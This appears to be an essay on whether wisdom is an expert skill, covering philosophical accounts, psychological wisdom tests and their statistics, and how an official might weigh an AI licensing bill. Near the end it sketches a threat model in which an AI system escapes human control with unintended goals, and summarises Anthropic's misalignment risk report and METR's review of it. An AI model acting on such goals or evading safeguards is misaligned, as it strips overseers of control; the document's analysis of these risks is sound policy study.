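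This later position is much closer to Swartwood's than the original objection was. If judging ends takes several skills, the second premise is false, and the remaining disagreement is about whether "wisdom" names one skill or a group of them. The number of skills matters to the official in practice, because an adviser who is good at testing a policy against her stated values might be poor at noticing that those values are wrong.

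### Experts who deliberate about their ends

In *Wisdom: A Skill Theory*, the philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai rejects the second premise. He argues that an expert can deliberate about final ends and that she should. He needs both claims. The tennis player at the accident can think about the worth of tennis, but that supports Tsai's view only if such thinking is sometimes part of being good at tennis.

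Swartwood, citing Tsai in support, argues that skill at teaching includes judging which ends to pursue. A new teacher may simply accept that her job is to get students through standardized tests. An expert teacher will have worked out whether to aim for test results, particular skills, good study habits or traits such as curiosity, and will have questioned what others told her about this. A critic could object that only pursuing given ends counts as skill, because people can practise that and find out how well they did. Swartwood replies that people can also practise judging ends if they have a method for it.

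The example is a good objection to the premise as it stands, but a teacher considers only what education should achieve. She can be excellent at her job without knowing whether her country should spend less on schools and more on hospitals. The official has to make that kind of comparison. Teaching makes it more credible that a skill could include such comparisons, though teaching itself does not include them.

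Swartwood also argues that most of his account would hold even if he were wrong about teaching. He separates the claim that wisdom is an expert skill from the claim that it shares certain features with expert skills, such as the five abilities. A zoologist who discovers a new kind of dog could infer that rat poison will harm it because its physiology is like that of other dogs, even if its hair is unusual. Swartwood thinks choosing ends is equally irrelevant to whether wise people need intuition, deliberation and the other abilities, since it makes none of them unnecessary.

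He is probably right, but that offers limited reassurance, because the studies of fire commanders and chess players did not test how well the commanders and players chose ends. The results therefore give little idea of how good anyone could become at it. Birondo accepts a similar limitation. He thinks virtue resembles expertise only if expertise includes judgment about ends and the right motives, and he doubts that studies of skill in the ordinary, narrower sense can teach us much about how people become virtuous.

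### Gandhi and the injured calf

Swartwood calls his method for judging ends "case-based critical reflection." A person tests her general values and principles against particular cases she is more confident about, and revises whichever seems less credible. His main example comes from Mohandas Gandhi, though he does not assume that Gandhi's decisions were wise.

A maimed calf was in agony at the Sabarmati Ashram, the community where Gandhi lived from 1917 to 1930, and a surgeon said it was beyond help. After discussing this with the community, Gandhi had someone kill it painlessly by injection. A neighbour objected that nobody has the right to take life, and that the killing betrayed *ahimsa*, the nonviolence they were all committed to.

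Gandhi first tested the neighbour's principle that taking life is always wrong. The principle implies that it is wrong to eat vegetables, to use disinfectant against mosquitoes, and to kill an armed man who is murdering everyone he meets. Few people can believe all of that on reflection, so Gandhi rejected the principle but kept the value of nonviolence, which he and the neighbour shared.

He then compared the calf's case to a clearer one, surgery. A surgeon who cuts a patient commits no violence, because he does it for the patient's benefit. Although surgeons cut people to save their lives and the injection ended the calf's, Gandhi argued that the ultimate purpose in both cases was to relieve suffering. His critics compared the calf to a sick person, whom nobody would kill merely for being ill. Gandhi replied that most sick people can recover or at least get help, but that if a friend were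 dying in fearful agony and nobody could do anything for him, ending his life would not be violence either.

Gandhi worked out a more careful principle from such cases. People may take life to sustain themselves or to protect those in their care, but only when they cannot avoid it. He did not count killing for the sake of the one who dies as violence. He also drew some guidance from the principle on a harder problem, the monkeys threatening to destroy the ashram's crops. If every harmless method failed and the community really needed the food, he could use the least harmful method that worked.

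Swartwood says this kind of reflection can show what a value requires in a particular case, how several values fit together, and whether a value deserves to be kept. The story of the calf illustrates the first well but barely illustrates the third, the one in dispute, because Gandhi never considers giving up nonviolence. Swartwood says Gandhi would have had a reason to abandon it if he had found no plausible way to spell it out. Swartwood's other examples come closer to a choice of ends. Someone might ask whether loyalty to one's country is more like loyalty to one's family or more like favouring one's own race, and give up patriotism as a result. Someone else might decide to leave the family butcher's shop after thinking about when it is wrong to contribute to suffering.

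An official could apply the method to the licensing bill. She might ask whether delaying AI is more like keeping a promising drug off the market until trials are complete, which most people accept, or more like forbidding the trials. To answer, she would at least have to say which features of the delay she thinks matter.

The method's results depend on the judgments a person starts with. A slave-owner confident that his conduct was right could make his principles fit that judgment and arrive at consistent but terrible ends. Swartwood partly guards against this by including dialogue with others and challenges from opposing views. Even so, while a chess player who improves wins more games, someone who becomes more consistent has not necessarily come closer to the truth about what is worth pursuing.

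### Schuster's dilemma

Schuster (2023), in *The Skill Model*, turns this contrast into a dilemma for some virtue ethicists who hold that right acts are right at least partly because a virtuous person would do them. This is stronger than saying that a virtuous person's choice is good evidence of what is right. A utilitarian, who thinks that right acts are those that produce the most well-being, could accept the weaker claim, since people of good character may be the best guides to which acts do so. To explain how a virtuous person knows what to do without following rules, these virtue ethicists compare her to someone with an ordinary skill.

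Schuster takes the example of a cook frying an egg sunny side up. Her own judgment of when it is done may be better than any recipe's instructions. But she is a good cook because she tends to produce good eggs. If the whites are raw or the yolk has set, she has normally failed, however skilled people think she is. We judge the eggs independently of the cook, and then judge her by them. If virtue works in the same way, there must be a standard for right action that does not depend on the virtuous person, and these virtue ethicists lose what makes their theory distinctive. If there is no such standard, virtue differs from cooking in the respect that made the comparison informative.

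The dilemma is a weaker objection to Swartwood's account of wisdom than to the theories Schuster attacks. Swartwood says that a wise person accurately identifies the reasons for acting one way or another, which suggests that the reasons don't depend on her judgment and that she can be wrong about them. He can therefore accept an independent standard, but he can't learn what that standard is from the comparison with firefighters. In *A Deontological Model of Moral Skill*, Schuster turns to duty-based ethics for a different model of moral skill.

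If Schuster is right about ordinary skills, then people can be skilled at choosing ends only if some ends are better than others regardless of what the person choosing thinks. An adviser could not be an expert on whether AI is going well if "well" meant "as this adviser would wish". The standard might still depend on other people. For example, whether a firm yolk is a fault depends partly on the taste of the person who will eat the egg.

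### What an expert would know about "well"

These philosophers write mainly about how a person should live, so applying their views to AI takes a further step. If the fixed-ends objection succeeds, an expert on making AI go well would know how to achieve that, but someone else would have to say what "well" means. There could then be different experts for different moral outlooks. One adviser might be excellent at making AI go well as utilitarians understand it, and another as Catholics do, but neither could tell the official whose understanding to adopt. Stichter quotes a similar idea from Bruce Weinstein, who argues that we can tell who lives better by the rules of a particular moral tradition without first deciding which tradition is correct.

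Stichter himself thinks a wise person would know how much things are worth relative to each other. He takes this from the philosopher Susan Wolf, who says that knowing the value of money means knowing when it is worth spending. Similarly, a wise adviser on the bill would have to know when a safer technology is worth two years without new medicines. Stichter adds that people should do this thinking together and watch for the effects of power. He cites Nancy Snow's work on how false ideas about the nature of women and enslaved African Americans led to false ideas of what a good life was for them, which suited those who held power over them. A company that sells AI likewise has an interest in a definition of "well" that counts useful products and leaves out harder questions about who controls them.

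For Swartwood, an expert would mainly know how to test and improve ends. Tsai (2023), in *Wisdom as Knowing How to Live Well*, points out that philosophers disagree about what such know-how is. Some take it to be knowledge of facts, in which case a wise person would know true statements about which ends matter and why. Others take it to be an ability, in which case she might judge ends well without being able to state what she knows. Tsai also quotes the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno's complaint that his colleagues have neglected the question of how anyone knows that something is good for a person. Until that question has a better answer, nobody can say with much confidence what an expert on "well" would know.

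Reasonable people may have different ends even after long reflection. The official's two colleagues, for example, might never agree on whether it would be good for most office work to end. Stichter doesn't assume that there is a single correct conception of a good life, but he thinks reflection can separate better conceptions from worse ones. This seems more plausible than the view that one of the colleagues is simply mistaken and that a wise enough adviser could say which. An expert could still rule out ends that rest on a factual error or on contempt for some group of people, show one colleague that he would not accept his own principle in other cases, and perhaps find a version of the bill that both could support.

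However, where several reasonable ends remain, her expertise would not entitle her to choose between them for everyone, and a vote might be a better way to decide. Two wise advisers could even disagree about the bill without either being mistaken. Both could still be experts by the performance definition, because they would avoid errors that most people make about ends.

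## What psychological tests of wisdom measure

Defining expertise by performance requires a way to tell good performances from poor ones. Fire officers can see whether a fire went out, but decisions about how to live or what to do about AI have no obvious equivalent. Psychologists have tried to supply one by testing people for wisdom. In the 1980s Paul Baltes and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin started what *Looking Beyond Linear* describes as the first psychological research programme on wisdom. Like Swartwood, they treated wisdom as a kind of expertise, but they also wanted to score it. Their test problems come from private life, so using the results to judge an adviser on the licensing bill needs further justification.

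### The Berlin procedure

In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) define wisdom as expert knowledge about the "fundamental pragmatics of life", which include how people develop, what they owe one another, what gives a life meaning, and how to plan and manage one. They accept that this subject is much vaguer than chess or physics, the kind of subject most earlier research on expertise covered. But they assume that people with some training can agree on how good an answer to a life problem is.

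A participant first practises thinking aloud and thinking about an imaginary person. The researchers present a short problem. In one such problem, a good friend telephones to say that they can't go on and have decided to commit suicide. In another, people look back over their lives and realize they have not achieved what they once planned. The participant says aloud what someone in that situation might consider and do, without knowing that this is a test of wisdom. The researchers record and transcribe the answer. Trained raters, working from a manual, then score the transcript from 1 to 7 on each of five criteria.

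Suppose a participant answers the problem about unfulfilled plans this way: "It depends how old she is. At thirty she can retrain, and at seventy she might do better to look at what she did instead. I'd have her write down everything she meant to do, and cross out whatever she only wanted because her father wanted it. Not everyone needs a big career, either." A rater might score it as follows.

| Criterion | What raters look for | Score | Reason |
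|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Knowledge of human nature, relationships and how lives develop | 3 | She knows that parents shape ambitions but says little else |
| Procedural knowledge | Ways to give advice, weigh goals and handle setbacks | 5 | She suggests a definite way to sort the goals |
| Lifespan contextualism | Attention to age, circumstances, culture and period | 5 | She compares a woman of thirty with one of seventy |
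| Value relativism | Tolerance of different values, without treating all values as equally good | 4 | She accepts that people want different things but leaves it there |
| Handling of uncertainty | Awareness of what one cannot know, and ways to deal with it | 1 | She never considers that her advice might fail |

The average is 3.6. Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for example above 5 on each, and this one doesn't exceed 5 on any. If the speaker had added that she had never met the woman and would want to hear how the exercise went before suggesting anything else, the rater might have raised the score for uncertainty from 1 to 4. The average would then be 4.2, although the advice would be the same.

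The scores are fairly consistent. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, and is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Baltes and Staudinger report correlations of about 0.50 to 0.77 between the criteria, and of 0.65 to 0.94 between adults' scores on two occasions a year apart. Raters do not always agree so well. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) used pairs of trained students, whose ratings on the same criterion correlated between 0.47 and 0.72. Glück and colleagues suspect that students make poorer raters than middle-aged academics.

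### Who scores well

If wisdom develops through experience with life problems, clinical psychologists should score well on these tests, because they spend their working lives helping people with such problems. Two Berlin studies compared them with people of similar age and education in other professions. The psychologists scored higher, but their average was only 3.8, near the middle of the scale and well below what the researchers counted as expert. Profession accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in scores, more than either intelligence or personality did on its own.

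To check whether they had written a test that suited their own profession, the Berlin psychologists tested people whom others considered wise. A panel of non-psychologists narrowed 156 well-known public figures down to 21, none of whom was a psychologist. The 21 did at least as well as clinical psychologists of the same ages, and better than any other group on the problem about the suicidal friend. Professional bias alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the psychologists' high scores, though both groups probably contained many educated people who were used to speaking about serious subjects.

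An Austrian study suggests that scores on the Berlin test may partly reflect schooling and fluency. Glück and colleagues used newspapers and radio to ask the public to nominate wise people, and 47 of the 82 nominees agreed to take part. They averaged 3.17 on the test, against 2.62 for 47 other people of similar age and the same mix of men and women. But 38 per cent of the nominees had a university degree, compared with under 9 per cent of the others. When the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary, the difference shrank and narrowly missed statistical significance. The nominations were also imperfect evidence of wisdom, because some nominators knew their nominees much better than others did.

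Age makes surprisingly little difference to average scores. Across four studies of 533 people aged 20 to 89, Baltes and Staudinger found no rise or fall in the average between about 25 and 75, and signs of a decline after that. They found some evidence that older people with helpful kinds of experience were more common among the top fifth of scorers, and predicted that the "world record" might belong to someone in their sixties. But living longer is not enough by itself. Twenty years of voting on technology bills would not make the official a better judge of them unless she had learned from the results.

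High scores also reflect more than intelligence. One of the Berlin studies compared wisdom scores with 33 measures of intelligence, personality, creativity and thinking style. Ten of these were useful predictors, and together they accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in wisdom scores. Intelligence and personality each contributed only 2 per cent that no other kind of measure could account for, while thinking style and creativity together contributed 15 per cent. A person's answers to other wisdom problems explained 19 per cent beyond what all 33 measures explained. The test therefore picks up something that the usual psychological tests miss, although this does not prove that it is wisdom.

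People gave better answers if they first discussed the problem with someone close to them and then had time to think alone. Imagining a conversation with a person they chose also helped. Scores improved by nearly one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores typically spread), which is large for such a simple change. An official could easily arrange something similar before a vote. It would probably make her answer richer by the Berlin criteria, but the study did not examine whether people who talked first also made better decisions.

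### Ardelt's objection and the Berlin reply

Monika Ardelt argues that the Berlin procedure measures intellectual knowledge about life, whereas wisdom is a quality of a person. According to Glück and colleagues, she objects that an intelligent person may give a very wise answer about a stranger's problem but act much less wisely when facing the same problem. Ardelt thinks of a wise person as someone who thinks deeply, looks at events from several sides and feels compassion for others. She measures these qualities with her own 39-item questionnaire, which includes statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem."

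The psychologist Judith Glück writes in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020) that, after more than twenty years of studying wisdom, she could probably give a high-scoring answer to almost any life problem. Yet in family arguments and long meetings she sometimes shouts and slams doors, or at least wants to. She thinks wise behaviour in real life also requires noticing and managing strong feelings, which matter much less when the problem is imaginary.

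In *The Two Faces of Wisdom*, Baltes and Kunzmann (2004) reply that there are several legitimate ways to study wisdom, including describing the best knowledge and judgment about difficult questions of life and studying wise people. They prefer the first, because even the wisest people only approximate wisdom. They also deny that their approach reduces wisdom to "cold" cognition. Their theory includes emotions, motives and social life as things that lead to wisdom, accompany it or result from it.

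This answers the charge that the Berlin group ignores feeling, but Ardelt's main point still holds. The raters do not score compassion or self-control, so a person can do well without showing either. Baltes and Staudinger acknowledged a version of the problem in 2000, when they considered adding a criterion for whether people use their knowledge for the good of themselves and others. In the Austrian study, Berlin scores were almost uncorrelated with scores on an empathy questionnaire (−0.01). They correlated at 0.22 with how wisely people talked about a serious conflict in their own past, which is low if both are supposed to measure the same quality.

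The objection matters less for advice on public policy than for private life. An official wants an adviser who can think well about someone else's problem, which is roughly what the Berlin procedure requires. But if an adviser's career or savings depend on what happens to the AI industry, the problem is also the adviser's own, and a high score would be a much poorer guide to how that person will judge the bill.

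### Wise reasoning and the common wisdom model

Another group of psychologists, around Igor Grossmann, studies how people reason about particular conflicts. *Wise reasoning*, by Oakes, Brienza and colleagues, describes a study in which Americans and Japanese people read newspaper articles about disputes between groups and between individuals. Interviewers asked them what would happen next, why, and what someone should do about it. Coders rated the answers for features such as recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, allowing that a situation could change, considering other viewpoints and looking for a compromise. Younger and middle-aged Japanese participants showed more of these features than Americans of the same ages. The official faces similar questions about what will happen and what to do about it.

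In 2020 Grossmann and other researchers proposed a common wisdom model, which they hoped would give the field a shared vocabulary. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the model as having two components, perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations.

Perspectival metacognition means monitoring and directing one's thinking by staying humble about what one knows, paying attention to context, and weighing other people's viewpoints and interests. It is broader than Swartwood's metacognitive ability, which is mainly knowing when to trust an intuition. An official using perspectival metacognition might notice that everyone she has consulted about the bill lives in a rich country, and ask how a two-year delay would look to a doctor in a poor one.

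The model includes a moral component because someone could do all this for bad purposes. A confidence trickster, for example, may be excellent at seeing things from his victim's point of view. Glück describes the component as including a general concern for others and attitudes such as compassion. That rules out the trickster, but an official who already cares about everyone may still not know whether earlier medicines matter more to people than a slightly lower risk of disaster. The model therefore leaves the disagreement over final ends unresolved.

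Glück agrees that both components are central to wisdom, but complains that the model contains only what most of the researchers surveyed could agree on. It has no clear place for empathy or emotional regulation. In an earlier survey she cites, 30 experts rated how important 47 characteristics are to wisdom, from 1 to 9. Recognizing the limits of one's knowledge scored highest, at 8.8, but empathy scored 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0. She therefore thinks the model describes wise reasoning well but leaves out parts of wise behaviour.

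The psychologist Justin Brienza and colleagues developed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale to bring measurement closer to real life. Participants recall a recent conflict with another person and reconstruct what happened, where and when, and what they thought and felt. They then answer questions about how they reasoned, such as whether they looked for a compromise or tried to see the conflict as an outsider would. In ordinary wisdom questionnaires, people describe what they are like in general, which invites flattering answers. By contrast, Oakes and colleagues report that scores on the new scale were not linked to a wish to look good, and in some cases were linked to less self-deception.

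### How much one person's score varies

Repeated tests show that someone who reasons wisely one day may not do so the next. In a Berlin diary study, adults described each day's most difficult situation for nine days and answered questions about how they had reasoned. Scores from different days correlated at only about 0.20. Later analyses attributed between 66 and 94 per cent of the variation in scores to differences within the same person rather than between people. Scores on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale correlated at 0.31 between different situations and 0.48 over time. Even among Austrians whom others had nominated as wise, scores from interviews on different days correlated at only 0.30.

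These numbers are a problem for anyone who thinks of wisdom as an expert skill, because an expert performs reliably well. They do not show that nobody is wiser than anybody else, however. If scores for any two days correlate at *r*, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between averages over two separate sets of *k* days:

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With *r* = 0.20 and *k* = 9, the result is about 0.69. So a single day is a poor guide to how someone usually reasons, while an average over nine days is a much better one, provided the days are reasonably comparable. An official who met an adviser once, on a good day, could easily misjudge how well he usually reasons.

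Some of the variation is systematic. People reason more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own, a pattern that Grossmann and a colleague named after King Solomon, who judged other people's disputes well but managed his own life badly. In the diary study, people also reasoned less wisely when they were with strangers than with colleagues, family or friends.

Psychologists can reduce the effect of self-interest by getting people to step back from a problem. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) describes an experiment with Americans who held strong political views. The researchers asked them to imagine that a candidate they opposed had become president. Half were to think about this as a US citizen living in the United States, and half as an Icelander living in Iceland.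 Those who took the Icelander's perspective were humbler about their knowledge, saw the situation as more open to change, and were more willing to discuss politics with people from the other side. Grossmann and Brienza say such effects are not large but seem to be reliable.

Results like these have led some researchers to doubt that wisdom belongs mainly to individuals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions the alternative that wisdom is a property of people together with their surroundings. If so, the official might gain as much from improving the conditions in which advisers work as from looking for unusually wise ones. For instance, she could ask them to consider the bill as if they were citizens of a country with no AI industry, and give them time to argue with one another before they answer. That would be useful even if stable differences between advisers are fairly large.

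### How far the measures agree

Several tests are meant to measure wisdom. If they all do, the same people should score well on each of them. Glück and colleagues gave four of the tests to the same group and found that the correlations between them were mostly low. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale covers topics such as painful experiences, humour and openness, and the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory covers inner peace and a sense of unity with others. The third was Ardelt's questionnaire, the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale. The fourth was the Berlin test, for which scores were available for 94 people.

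| | Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Self-Transcendence Inventory | Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Transcendence Inventory | 0.50 | | |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | 0.26 | 0.58 | |
| Berlin test | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that two tests share only about 6 per cent of their variation. Someone near the top on Ardelt's questionnaire could easily be in the lower half on the Berlin test. Format explains part of the difference, since people describe themselves on three of the tests and solve a problem on the fourth. But it can't explain all of the difference, because scores on Ardelt's questionnaire and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, both self-descriptions, correlate hardly any better with each other than with scores on the Berlin test.

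There may be several kinds of wisdom. Glück and colleagues suggested that some tests measure what people have learned from their own lives, others how they think about life in general, and others how much they care about people. This division fitted the way the test items grouped together fairly well, but its predictions about which abilities and traits would go with each kind mostly failed. For example, the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale is largely about oneself, yet its strongest link was with skill in dealing with other people's emotions.

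Wisdom is particularly awkward to measure by self-description, because a wise person is supposed to know her limits and may give herself a lower score than a foolish person would. Earlier research also found that people who deceive themselves in a flattering way score somewhat higher on both Ardelt's questionnaire and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, so an adviser who strongly agrees that he looks at all sides of a problem may just think well of himself.

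The choice of test therefore affects what researchers conclude about wise people. In *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022) combined the results of many studies and separated wisdom that people report in themselves from wisdom that raters see in their answers. They write in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people who describe themselves as wise also report more satisfaction with life, better relationships and greater self-acceptance, among other things. The only links they mention for the ability to find wise solutions to dilemmas are with a desire to grow and a sense of purpose. The common belief that wisdom makes people happy may therefore rest largely on people who describe themselves as both wise and happy.

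### Whether high scorers get things right

Psychological tests of wisdom mostly score the reasoning around a verdict, though an official choosing an adviser would want to know whether high scorers reach better verdicts. Baltes and Staudinger published sample answers to a problem about a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. The low-scoring speaker called this a crazy idea and said that one must tell her marriage is impossible. The high-scoring speaker agreed that marriage at 15 is generally not a good thing, but pointed out that the girl might be terminally ill, might just have lost her parents, or might live in another culture. This speaker also thought about how to talk to her. Both speakers would reach the same verdict for most 15-year-olds. The second answer scores higher because of its reasoning, and is probably better mainly in unusual cases.

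A high score does not guarantee a correct verdict, and a correct verdict can score low. Suppose the official asks two advisers whether companies would move their training runs abroad if the bill passed. One explains that it depends on the company, that firms and governments see the matter differently, and that nobody can be sure. The other says flatly that most will have left within a year. Raters using the Berlin criteria would prefer the first answer. But if most companies did leave within a year, the second adviser's forecast would have been more useful. He might only have been lucky, and one forecast cannot show which adviser is better. Comparing fifty forecasts from each might show this, but the Berlin procedure does not collect them.

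A person can also handle uncertainty well enough to impress a rater without being uncertain about the right things. Someone who says "I could be wrong" after every statement shows awareness of her limits, but doesn't help the official decide which statements to rely on. A good forecaster would be more confident in some statements than in others, and would be right more often about the ones she was more confident in.

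Researchers could compare wisdom scores with what actually happened only when the judgment is a forecast. If the judgment is an evaluation, they would have to compare the scores with some account of what is good, and people disagree about what is good.

Some indirect evidence suggests that features of wise reasoning help with forecasting. Oakes and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 work to support the claim that open-mindedness can help people forecast events in society. Grossmann and Brienza likewise say that appreciating diverse viewpoints makes geopolitical forecasts more accurate. Each claim concerns a single feature of wise reasoning, and Tetlock's work came more than a decade before the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. People who score well on that scale also seem somewhat less prone to certain errors, such as believing that they are less biased than others. Avoiding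 such errors should help people judge accurately, but does not guarantee it.

Oakes and colleagues describe a survey that followed 4,963 Americans over time. Those with a humbler and more open outlook reported a better balance of positive to negative emotions twenty years later, but happier people did not clearly become wiser. This is better evidence than surveying people once, and it supports the idea that wise reasoning helps people live well. But people can become more content without becoming better at predicting events or choosing policies.

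Reasoning that produces moderate opinions is not necessarily more accurate either. During the 2015 protests in Baltimore over police violence, people who identified strongly with the protesters or the police tended to have very unfavourable opinions of the other side. Grossmann and Brienza report that those who reasoned more wisely had more balanced attitudes towards both. This probably made it easier for them to talk to each other, but it made them more accurate only if the truth lay in between. If one adviser puts the chance of a serious AI accident at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, an official who settles on 10 has found a compromise, but one of her advisers may have been right.

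The main accounts of the field contain little direct evidence that people with high wisdom scores judge more accurately. Baltes and Staudinger wrote in 2000 that they had no evidence on whether people who excelled at their tasks also managed their own lives better. In *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022), Glück and Nic Weststrate think researchers have not yet developed a comprehensive measure that predicts wise behaviour in real life. Dong and colleagues examined how wisdom scores relate to age, intelligence, personality, narcissism, self-esteem, well-being and the wish to look good, but not how they relate to accuracy.

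The newspaper study could have provided a small test of this kind, because its participants predicted what would happen next in real-world disputes and coders rated how wisely they reasoned. A dedicated study could give people the Berlin problems, collect their forecasts on questions whose answers will be known within a year, and check whether high scorers forecast better than others of equal intelligence and knowledge. A positive result would give the official some reason to prefer high scorers when she needs a forecast. At present, a high score is better evidence that someone will notice considerations others miss than that the person will weigh them correctly.

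### How a wisdom model could be validated

Glück thinks wisdom is harder to validate than most psychological qualities. Psychologists can design a problem that requires intelligence and say what an intelligent solution would be. But she suspects they would need a lot of wisdom themselves to recognize a wise solution to a truly complex life problem. She proposes four ways to make progress anyway.

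Researchers can test a model of wisdom against how ordinary people use the word "wise". They might describe someone dealing with a crisis, vary whether she acts from compassion or cold calculation, and ask people how wise she seems. They can also ask experts, as was done for the common wisdom model. Both methods show whether a model fits what people mean by the word, but they wouldn't reveal a mistake that nearly everyone shares, for instance if people tend to take a calm manner as a sign of good judgment.

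Her third proposal is to test a model's predictions. Glück expects wisdom to stay level with age for most people and to peak in early old age for a small group, but says she has yet to see a measure that shows this pattern. She admits such tests are partly circular, because researchers take their predictions from the same ideas about wisdom that they want to test. Testing forecast accuracy would be less circular, because events determine whether a forecast was right, whatever the researchers believe. A model in which wise people understand complex situations better should predict that high scorers make more accurate forecasts about at least some of those situations.

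Finally, Glück borrows thought experiments from philosophy. To find out whether a quality is part of wisdom, she asks whether a person could be wise without it, whether a person could have it and not be wise, and whether increasing it would make someone wiser. She concludes that moral grounding is necessary but not sufficient for wisdom. She thinks gratitude is common among wise people but not part of wisdom.

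She does not apply the questions to accuracy, but they suit it well. Someone who usually misjudged the results of her choices could hardly be wise in Swartwood's sense, because she would not reliably act well. Someone could forecast brilliantly and still be unwise, like Swartwood and Tiberius's polymath scientist. An official who became better at predicting the licensing bill's effects would probably make wiser decisions about it, as long as she already cared about the right things. If these answers are correct, accuracy is part of wisdom in much the same way as moral grounding is, and a test that never compares people's judgments with what happens omits a necessary part of wisdom.

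## Whether judging AI futures calls for wisdom or for domain knowledge

The official's three advisers already make forecasts for a living. If their knowledge is enough, she needs good specialists and has no use for a wise adviser. The case for a separate kind of expertise has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether AI goes well, and what to do about it, depends on many fields and on values.
2. No field's knowledge settles how to weigh all of these against one another.
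3. People differ in how well they weigh them, because some have learned to do it better than others.
4. There is therefore a wisdom-type expertise about AI.

This argument extends Swartwood's account of wisdom to AI. Its conclusion requires a slightly stronger premise than premise 3, because the best of a hundred poor judges may still judge poorly.

### The delay in numbers

Suppose the advisers agree that there is a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe without the licensing bill, and that the two-year delay would cut it to 4 per cent. The economist puts the cost at 500 billion dollars. On a simple cost-benefit rule, the delay is worth having if

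$$(0.05 - 0.04) \times V > C$$

where *V* is the value of avoiding a catastrophe and *C* is the cost of the delay. The official should therefore support the bill if avoiding a catastrophe is worth more than 50 trillion dollars. The machine-learning researcher and the arms-control specialist know nothing in their own fields that would tell her whether it is.

The economist might use the price that governments already put on lives when they decide about road barriers or air pollution. At ten million dollars a life, a catastrophe that killed five million people would reach the threshold. But governments often base that price on how much extra pay people accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Because it reflects small risks that people accept for themselves, it is a poor guide to how much a society should pay to avoid its own destruction, or to what risks a company may impose on people who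 never agreed to them.

Future lives raise a further difficulty, because economists usually discount later benefits. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a life saved in 200 years counts for about a seventh of a life saved today, and at 4 per cent, about one 2,550th. An economist can work out the result for any rate, but whether a life matters less because it comes later is a moral question.

The official could count deaths instead of using prices. Suppose that two million people would die because new medicines arrived two years late. If "catastrophe" means that all eight billion people die, cutting the risk by one percentage point prevents 80 million deaths on average, far more than the delay causes. If it means a disaster that kills 100 million, the same cut prevents one million deaths, half as many as the delay causes. Her advisers could easily agree on 5 per cent while meaning different things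 by "catastrophe". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides of the debate often use words such as "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" as if they meant the same.

She may also care about how likely each outcome is, which an average doesn't show. The delay has a one in a hundred chance of preventing the catastrophe. In the other 99 cases, two million people die and the delay prevents nothing. Some people think she should accept that gamble if the average is good enough, while others think near-certain deaths should count for more. None of her three advisers can settle this through professional knowledge.

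### What the two percentages contain

The 5 and 4 per cent are not measurements from any one field either. Suppose the advisers reached them by multiplying four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | No delay | Delay | Delay, while other countries continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI system that could escape human control | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| It has harmful goals that nobody intended | 40% | 40% | 40% |
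| Safeguards fail to stop it | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| The failure ends in catastrophe | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | **5%** | **4%** | **5%** |

The researcher could make a reasonable attempt at the first two rows. The third depends partly on how well companies guard their systems and how honest their staff are, and the fourth on how quickly governments react. In the last column, the delay still gives researchers time to improve the safeguards, but the failure is now more likely to happen in a country whose government hides it, which cancels the whole benefit. Someone has to combine the two specialists' answers, because the researcher would miss this if he considered only the safeguards, and the arms-control specialist would miss it if she did not know how much the safeguards could improve.

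Real estimates vary far more than these. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports the estimate of a leading researcher at Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. If the delay removes a fifth of the risk whatever its size, it lowers the risk by almost 20 percentage points on Yampolskiy's estimate, 2 points on an estimate of 10 per cent, and effectively nothing on LeCun's. The official therefore has to decide whose estimate to rely on before she can begin the calculation.

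### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Companies now publish overall judgments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July, includes a section on misalignment, in which AI models act on goals their developers did not intend. The section rests on eight claims, which Anthropic mostly grades in words. For example, Anthropic considers its models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the company could limit the harm from a widespread misalignment it had failed to notice. It then gives one overall assessment. Verbal grades can't be added up, so somebody had to judge how much the weaker claims mattered.

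In October, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

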